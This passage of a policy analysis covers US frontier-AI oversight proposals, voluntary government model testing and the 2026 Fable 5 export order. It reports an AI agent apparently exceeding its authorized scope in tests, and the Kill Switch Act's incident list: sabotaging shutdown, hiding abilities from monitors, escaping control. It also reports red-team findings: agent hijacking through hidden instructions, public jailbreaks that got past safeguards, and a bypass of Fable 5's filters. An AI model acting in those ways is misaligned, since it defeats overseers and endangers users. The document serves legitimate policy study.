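Emergency orders address the worst cases in Bullock's criticism, but a developer could still ignore its auditor about less urgent dangers. The developer would have to describe its response within 14 days, the auditor would give an opinion on whether that response was adequate, and a redacted version of the auditor's original report would become public. Obernolte's bill seems to be written with some refusals in mind. An auditor would normally lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, but it could keep the license by showing that it had recommended the right fix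 and the developer had not made it.

If one of the largest developers had built the model in the biological weapon example, its auditor could demand to see the safety tests before release. Once the auditor decided the danger was imminent, it would have three days to tell the Secretary. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which probably covers a release planned for next week. The Secretary could then block the release until the developer fixed the safeguards.

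A smaller developer would have no licensed auditor, so the warning might have to come from the center. If it did, the regulatory-use ban in H.R. 9363 would hinder an emergency order, just as it would hinder export controls. Congress would need to add an exception for emergency orders to make the two bills work together.

#### Trahan's rewrite

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary on 19 November but had not yet released the full text.

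The largest reported change is to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The July bill would stop states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. Trahan's version would displace only weaker state laws, so a developer that satisfied the Commerce Department might still have to meet a stricter California standard. None of the reported changes would move testing, or the power to stop a model, to a different body.

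### Cantwell's framework

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would divide the work differently. Under her six-point framework of 7 October 2026, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including safeguards against loss of control and against AI agents escaping developers' test environments. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report serious incidents.

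The framework is a set of principles with no legislative text. It does not specify who would enforce the standards or how. A committee aide told Roll Call that those details would emerge as the senators drafted a bill, and that the penalties could be civil or criminal depending on the violation.

Eight months earlier, Cantwell had co-sponsored S. 3952, which proposed voluntary standards and testing. NIST does the technical work under both proposals, but developers could not ignore the result under the October framework. Cantwell would also need to replace the confidentiality clause in S. 3952, because outside testers and whoever enforces the standards would need to see some confidential content.

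The aide used biological weapons as an example of a test that needs national security expertise, and suggested that outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. So government specialists would probably test the model in our example, and NIST's standard would describe the safeguards it needs. If the model failed, the developer would be out of compliance. Nobody has written the enforcement clause, which would determine whether anyone could stop the release. A power to seek a court order might stop it, but if the penalty were a fine, a rich developer could pay it and release the model anyway.

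### Slow hand-offs

When Congress separates testing from enforcement, the people who find a danger have to warn the people who can act on it. Positive train control took half a century largely because the body that wanted it had no power to require it. The FRONTIER Act's process is much faster on paper. An auditor has 72 hours to warn the Secretary, who can issue a provisional order without first notifying the developer if there is no time to do so.

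But the auditor refers the matter only for the Secretary's "consideration", and the referral clause sets no deadline for a decision, so a Secretary who disliked the warning could leave it unanswered. The Transportation Secretary's duty to answer the NTSB in writing would be a good model, with a deadline of a few days instead of 90.

The system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to be assessed within a year after the under secretary licensed the first auditor with room for a client. If licensing took three months, the first compulsory assessment might come 21 months after the bill became law. The Secretary could presumably issue emergency orders before then, but without licensed auditors looking for grounds to issue them.

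Bullock argues that this is a reason to start before the federal government needs to intervene seriously, because it cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. That is a fairly strong reply, since waiting would not make a new program's first year any faster. A single regulator might not act sooner either, since the NSA could miss its own deadline under Gottheimer's bill.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

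Under both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own licensed auditor and would presumably pay the bill. Discussing a new Illinois law on AI audits, Bullock says standards can fall under such an arrangement because auditors compete for clients, and clients prefer the auditor who causes the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing could prevent this, because a regulator could set minimum requirements and remove auditors that approve everything.

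Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The best evidence on how to remedy this conflict of interest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that had to hire pollution auditors. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories in that group reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

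Neither federal bill assigns auditors in this way. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to tie payment for the annual framework audits to the results, and it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed auditors to the under secretary. It also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone can prove willful misconduct. That might persuade good firms to enter the business, but it leaves the loss of a license as almost the only penalty a careless auditor faces for a mistake.

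Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, hopes it will create a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition will improve audits only if customers want thorough ones, and a developer about to release a model often wants the audit done quickly. The market would also be small. If only five companies needed a licensed auditor, a firm with two of them as clients would depend heavily on both. Congress could keep private auditors and avoid most of this problem by letting the under secretary assign them and pay them from fees on developers. The June draft already had the center collecting such fees.

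### NIST's neutral standing

If NIST became a regulator, it might lose some of industry's cooperation in fields unrelated to AI safety, such as semiconductors and cybersecurity. The June draft, as Bullock reads it, would address this by moving the center out of NIST, though that would put some distance between the center and the laboratories and experts it works with now. The FRONTIER Act would create a separate office for the regulatory work and leave NIST as it is.

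The worry seems overstated for compulsory access. NIST has had subpoena power over building failures since 2002 and still describes itself as non-regulatory. The precedent is imperfect because NIST investigates buildings only after rare disasters and seldom needs the owner's goodwill again. The center works with the same few developers on one model after another, so a subpoena could do more damage to those relationships. But a right of access would also make it less dependent on the developers' goodwill.

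Cantwell's framework would put more strain on NIST. NIST already writes some mandatory computer security standards, but they bind federal agencies, not private companies. If its AI standards automatically bound developers, any disputed sentence could cost a company money, so companies would send lawyers to meetings where they now send engineers. Congress could avoid much of this by having NIST publish the standards and a different office decide whether to adopt them as rules, though each revision would then take longer to become binding.

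## What voluntary access has delivered

A legal right of access matters most when developers refuse access. So far, the largest American developers have mostly given it to the center voluntarily. Five have signed agreements with the center, and its staff have tested unreleased models with the safeguards removed. The tests have found serious faults, and developers have fixed some of them. There is much less evidence that the center's findings have delayed or stopped a release. The government also publishes so little about its testing that outsiders cannot tell how often its requests went unmet.

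### Agreements with five developers

The center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a document that records how two parties intend to work together and is usually not enforceable in court. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The table gives the terms from two NIST announcements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

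| Date announced | Developers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research on measuring and reducing risks |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before and after release; targeted research; testing in classified settings |
| 5 May 2026 | Earlier partners, renegotiated | Changes to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan |

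The 2026 announcement does not name the earlier partners. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits, because they were the two companies with agreements from 2024.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. This may be the most valuable access the center gets. An ordinary model refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. If the center tested only the ordinary version, it could mistake a dangerous model with good safeguards for a harmless one, and someone might later get around those safeguards.

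No law required developers to supply these versions, which supports the argument that cooperation gets testers more than a bare legal demand would. The support is only moderate because under a law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government could remove the safeguards itself.

The announcements refer to access "prior to" release, but neither specifies how many days the center has to test a model, whether there is a penalty for supplying one late, or whether a developer can object to publication. The agreements may settle some of these points in private.

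Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, but its list of five leaves out Meta, which also develops advanced models. Neither NIST nor Tom's Hardware explains why. Meta may have declined, or the center may not have asked. Kelly said in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her staff, but Google's agreement did not appear until nearly two years later. The center may have tested some Google models informally in the meantime.

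Anthropic kept its voluntary agreement with the center during a dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court in May. Anthropic is only one company, and it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Commerce Department while fighting the Pentagon, but its case counts against the prediction that developers will withdraw as soon as cooperation becomes awkward.

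The companies may have signed the new agreements partly to avoid strict rules, which Hersey sees as one reason developers share models. The day before the center announced the agreements, news reports claimed that the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release. A single day is too short to negotiate three agreements, so the reports cannot have caused them, but the companies may have anticipated the idea.

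### Three evaluations

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders can judge only those the center or a developer has described. Three of these differ a good deal in how the center got access and what happened afterwards.

#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024

The center and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They examined its skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tested the strength of its safeguards. In one group of tasks, the model had to improve other machine learning models. On a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 100 meant matching the best human result, it averaged 57, against 48 for the best earlier model in the comparison.

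The center tried jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) that anyone could find online, and most of them got past the safeguards. The testers noted that this was also true of other companies' models, and that their own time and resources had been limited.

They published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release. It describes no change to the model or to Anthropic's plans. The center had access and found a weakness, but the whole industry shared it, and neither Anthropic nor the testers seem to have treated it as a reason to delay the release.

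#### ChatGPT Agent, 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses the web and operates a computer for its user. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the center's staff early access so they could learn how the system worked. The staff then attacked the released version and found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

The center's attack combined these flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack worked about half the time and could let the attacker take over the computer session and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

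This is probably the best published example of voluntary testing working as intended. Skilled government staff attacked the product for free, and the company, which had an interest in the result, repaired it almost at once. Finding the flaws before customers were using the system would have been better, though early access seems to have helped the center find them at all. The fix was also cheap and hurt nobody's business, so the case does not show how OpenAI would respond to a finding that called for a long delay.

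#### DeepSeek, 2025

The center needed no agreement to test three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone could download them. Its staff ran the models on government-controlled servers and published the results on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

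DeepSeek had already released the models, so the center could only warn people who might use them. Access is mainly a problem with models that developers keep on their own servers, including most of the leading American ones.

### Fixes are easier to find than delays

NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the 2026 agreements. The ChatGPT Agent repair fits that description. NIST did not claim in either of its announcements that the center's work had delayed or cancelled a release.

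Developers themselves imposed the best-known restraints of 2026, apart from the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April so they could strengthen their defenses before wider availability. OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

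These decisions weaken the claim that a developer will always release a dangerous model for fear of falling behind its rivals. But they do little to show that the center's findings matter, since both companies had their own evidence.

The center may have had more influence than the record suggests. A developer that received a bad result could postpone its launch by two weeks without telling anyone, and the center would have no reason to embarrass it by saying so. But Congress cannot credit the center for delays that nobody can see, and evidence has become harder to find since the center stopped publishing its research in 2026.

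Better access would not solve every problem with the tests either. The Associated Press quotes Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, on the weakness of checking only the end result. An agent might book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester who checked only the booking would miss. To catch such mistakes, the center needs a full record of the agent's steps as well as the model.

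### The executive order of June 2026

In May, President Trump postponed signing an earlier draft of the order hours before the ceremony, then quietly signed a revised version on 2 June, according to The Washington Times (2026). The main change was to the length of early access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

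The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
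3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems, such as power grids.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although several news reports describe them as coming before its public release. The release to trusted partners would normally happen first, so the government might have the model for more than 30 days before its public launch. A developer can also offer fewer than 30 days of access, or none.

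The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. It is mostly meant to give defenders a head start, which a voluntary process can do reasonably well. It also covers only cyber capabilities. The model in the biological weapon example would not qualify unless it also had strong cyber capabilities, so its developer would have to take it to the center under a separate agreement.

The center has no named role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. The government now has two voluntary channels for testing, and the one the president ordered runs mainly through other agencies.

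#### The disclaimer on licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot turn the 30 days into a compulsory review by interpreting the order broadly. The disclaimer does not bind Congress, which could still pass Gottheimer's bill. A later section also preserves the authority that other laws already give agencies.

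The order also calls for limits on how the government may "use" what a developer provides. The limits might only bar officials from copying the model for their own purposes, or they might work like the regulatory-use ban in H.R. 9363. The details are in the framework that agencies wrote to carry out the order, and the White House has kept that framework secret.

### How many developers have used the 30 days

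Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The order does not require anyone to publish a list of participants or the results of a review.

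Only OpenAI has clearly confirmed taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes his remarks to Axios about the voluntary process: "But we of course did it." He called the review productive, but the article mentions no change to the model or its release date.

Google probably used the framework too. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon, it was arranging government access and planned to release the model only after testing with federal agencies and a small group of partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. That sounds like the framework, but Google may have been acting under its separate agreement with the center.

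So the public count is one confirmed participant and one likely one. The true number could be higher. The White House discussed the framework with Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating. The agency wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, but voluntary access can provide that only if every developer agrees.

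The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the secrecy, objecting that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, as independent assessors. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to a leading model is valuable and companies cannot tell whether they qualify.

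Semafor's columnist is more relaxed, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the reviews are mainly useful for warning the government about what is coming. On that view, publishing the details would gain little and might help adversaries. This is a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, but a poor one for hiding how many developers take part. Congress needs that number to judge whether a voluntary system works, and DiMolfetta's report on the NSA suggests that even this is hard to get from officials.

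### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. The pact is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and mostly concerns how companies should supervise themselves. The signatories include Meta, which was not on the center's list of agreements in May.

The companies later agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

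None of these commitments gives the government a model to test. They might still produce useful information, because an auditor inside a company can see things that a tester with a finished model cannot. But the company hires the auditor, and the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". The first deadlines fall at the end of December, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep these promises.

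### Britain's institute and its disputes over access

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement, and its experience is the best evidence of what voluntary testing can achieve. Its annual budget is about eight times the center's $10 million, according to Associated Press figures. It works with many of the same companies, including Microsoft, which announced a similar agreement with the institute alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

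In April 2026 the institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Mythos. The model was not available to the public, so the institute needed Anthropic's consent to test it. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate on that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but three successes show that it could do the task. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to real companies, because the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

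The institute has also found weaknesses that developers then worked on. During 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI said some of them led to engineering fixes. By the end of that year the institute had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it attacked. The work was getting harder, though. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute's reports may have contributed to that improvement, but developers were also working on safeguards themselves.

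Getting access took longer than the British government had hoped. Leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them, including OpenAI and Meta, had not yet given the British institute early access. By the end of that year the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so some of the delay was probably spent working out terms.

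Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that access can again come late. The company released the model in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterwards, according to Time. That August, about 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google said it was honoring them. The institute could not compel Google to provide its next model sooner.

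These disputes were mostly over timing. Developers have rarely refused all access in public, but providing a model late can defeat the purpose of a pre-deployment evaluation almost as much as refusing access. The British results, however, suggest that money and skilled staff matter a great deal even without a legal right of access. The center's public record is probably thinner partly because of its budget, which compulsory access would not increase.

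### The EU AI Office

The European Union has made oversight compulsory. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and require access, including to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

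The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Developers must test these models and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before release. The European system is therefore closer to NHTSA's oversight of cars than to the FDA's approval of drugs.

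These powers were four months old at the start of December 2026, and there is not yet a prominent case of the Commission using them to compel access to a model or have one withdrawn. The lack of a case is weak evidence for or against compulsion. The law encourages the office to talk to a developer before making a formal demand, and those talks can be private. A developer might also cooperate early to avoid a demand. Many older models have until August 2027 to comply, which further limits what the office could have done so far.

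The EU has more legal power than the American center over a company that refuses to cooperate. In July 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta still has those duties, and the Commission can still demand information and access. If a developer turns down an agreement with the American center, the center can ask again or wait for the model to go on sale.

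## Who acts when a model is judged dangerous

Other parts of the government can regulate developers even if the center has no power over them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The Commerce Secretary made that decision under export controls, which mainly govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The center could not have issued the order, and nothing public suggests it asked for one.

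### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Secretary Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Its main demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license before sending either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person.

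The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving them a controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license without setting a rule for anyone else. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on two authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military's intelligence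 service. The letter would stay in force until the department replaced it, and violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

Officials gave two different reasons. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026). An administration official told Axios that the technology had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Both are reasons for a delay, but the first fits the regulation much better.

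It is also unclear how much chance Anthropic had to act first. The same official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said Amodei spoke with officials after the government had told the company that controls were coming. Both accounts could be true if the earlier request went to someone other than Amodei.

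### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's results are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese spies would not have denied them the ability Amazon demonstrated.

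Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whose account is the closest thing to an outside check. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she explains that the researchers tested known vulnerabilities and code they had planted flaws in. They found no new vulnerabilities in real software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

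The government could still have had reason to worry, because a prompt that gets a model to do one blocked task may also work on a more dangerous one, and Amazon's researchers tested only a narrow set of tasks. But officials have published no technical evidence that the prompt worked on a more dangerous task. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

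### How access came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The company reports that the classifier works in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

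The center's clearest role came during those weeks, when its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. It may also have examined the safeguards before 9 June under its testing agreement, but Anthropic mentions only "the US government" when describing that work. Nobody has said publicly whether Lutnick consulted the center before signing the letter.

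The center has not published its findings, but if Anthropic has described the center's view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that their department had just treated as inadequate. A good test result may have helped Anthropic get the controls lifted, and the negotiations may have helped too.

Those negotiations produced promises about future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards". Anthropic also promised selected agencies earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These commitments are voluntary in that no statute requires them, but Anthropic made them while its best products were under a license requirement.

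The order affected OpenAI too. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman accepts the case for extensive safety testing but adds, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Without sending OpenAI a similar public order, the administration got much of what a licensing agency could have required.

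### Improvised licensing or sufficient power?

Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". He objects that officials had to improvise with laws Congress had not designed for frontier AI and that Anthropic got no due process, though he does not claim to know whether the order was wise. A tailored statute could have specified what evidence the government needed, how Anthropic could challenge it and when the company could expect a decision. The export control act instead exempts the department from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

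Four House members raised similar concerns on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process the export control act sets out for emerging technologies. They asked for answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have replied publicly.

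Obernolte signed that letter on the day he introduced H.R. 9363. A week later, with Fable 5 still offline, the House Science Committee approved his bill, which gave the center no power to regulate. The letter and the bill are compatible, since he was also working on separate legislation for frontier developers. But under H.R. 9363 alone, officials facing another dangerous model would again have to use whatever powers they could find.

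In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, it had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic has reason to want rules that also bind its competitors, but that does not affect whether its criticism of the process is right.

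The opposing reading is that the existing powers worked. Officials learned of a possible danger, the models went offline within hours of the letter, and Anthropic improved the safeguards before Fable 5 returned. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". If Commerce can already do this, the center can focus on testing and keep its good relations with developers.

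That argument depends too much on Anthropic's inability to identify foreign customers. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have complied with the order and kept selling to Americans. In the biological weapon example, an American planning an attack could still have bought access. Export controls also have little effect on a dangerous model that a developer's American employees use inside the company.

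The legal basis is also uncertain. Someone who uses Fable 5 online receives its answers, while the model stays on a server. It is hard to say whether providing that access counts as exporting the model, and Anthropic obeyed the order without asking a court to decide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the controls on access as unprecedented and a source of uncertainty for cloud computing. A developer that challenged such an order in court might win, or might keep selling during the case if a judge suspended the order.

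Several missing facts would help decide between the readings.

| Question | Answer that would favor Bullock | Answer that would favor existing powers |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked only what other models could already do | Classified tests showed that it unlocked much more dangerous abilities |
| What did officials do before the letter? | They acted without consulting the center or explaining the problem to Anthropic | They gave Anthropic a specific warning and it refused to act |
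| Why did they lift the controls? | Anthropic made promises unrelated to the danger | The center's tests showed that the new safeguards fixed the problem |
| Would the order survive a lawsuit? | A court would find that the law did not cover access to a model | A court would uphold the order |

The public evidence favors Bullock. Speed is an advantage of the existing powers, but a statute could allow quick temporary orders and still require officials to give reasons soon afterwards. But his argument does not show that the center should issue those orders. The Commerce Secretary or another official could issue them under the same procedure, with the center supplying the technical evidence.

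### Talk of licensing on the FDA's model

In the spring of 2026, senior administration officials were considering mandatory licensing of frontier models before release, similar to the FDA's approval of drugs, according to Bullock, who does not name the officials. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios attributes this to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who feared that the biggest developers would capture the regulator.

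Ten days later the Commerce Department required a license for two models that were already on the market. This was much narrower than an FDA for AI, because other developers could still release models without a license. But it was in some ways harsher on Anthropic, which, unlike a drug company, had no published standard to meet.

Sacks's concern about capture also applies to this kind of bargaining. A large developer can send senior executives to negotiate with the Commerce Secretary, as Anthropic did, but a small one may struggle to get a meeting. Favoritism is also harder for outsiders to detect in private negotiations than in decisions made under a published standard.

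### The emergency shutdown bill

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It would require large developers to be able to cut off users' access to their systems and shut the systems down. The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that each used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could change those definitions by rule.

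The bill would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
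- It does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Fable 5 finding would not have qualified, because it came from a test and involved none of them. A finding by the center about an unreleased biological weapon model would not qualify either. Homeland Security might have to wait until someone had used the model to kill people, which is a serious gap in a bill about emergencies.

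The exclusion for testing also makes it unclear whether the hack of Hugging Face would count as an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to the hack, but the bill's text dates from 13 July, before the hack became public. OpenAI said the hack occurred "during an internal evaluation", so it could argue that the exclusion applies. The government could answer that the test stopped being controlled once the agents attacked another company. The sponsors should settle this in the bill, because Homeland Security would have no express power to change the definition of an incident.

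The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, would allow action before anyone is hurt.

| | Fable 5 order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds for an order | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Chance to object | No formal hearing | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision due five days later | Quick hearing |
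| Time limit on the order | None | None | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable |
| Court review | Very limited | Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal court |

Under Lieu's bill, the shutdown would continue while the Secretary considered a petition, and an unanswered petition would count as denied. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. Homeland Security would also have to explain each order to Congress. The bill would provide considerably more process than Anthropic received, and the department could still act immediately.

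### What the regulatory-use ban would have changed

H.R. 9363 is not law, so this assessment is based on its text. The bill's ban would probably not have prevented the Fable 5 order, because the ban covers information that a company gives the center's director, and nothing public indicates that Amazon's report reached the government that way.

The answer would probably be the same if Amazon had given its report to the center. The House text forbids governments to use a company's information to regulate "such covered entity", meaning the company that provided it. A covered entity can be a company that builds or evaluates advanced models, so Amazon would qualify. The ban would protect Amazon's related activities, but Commerce could still use the report against Anthropic.

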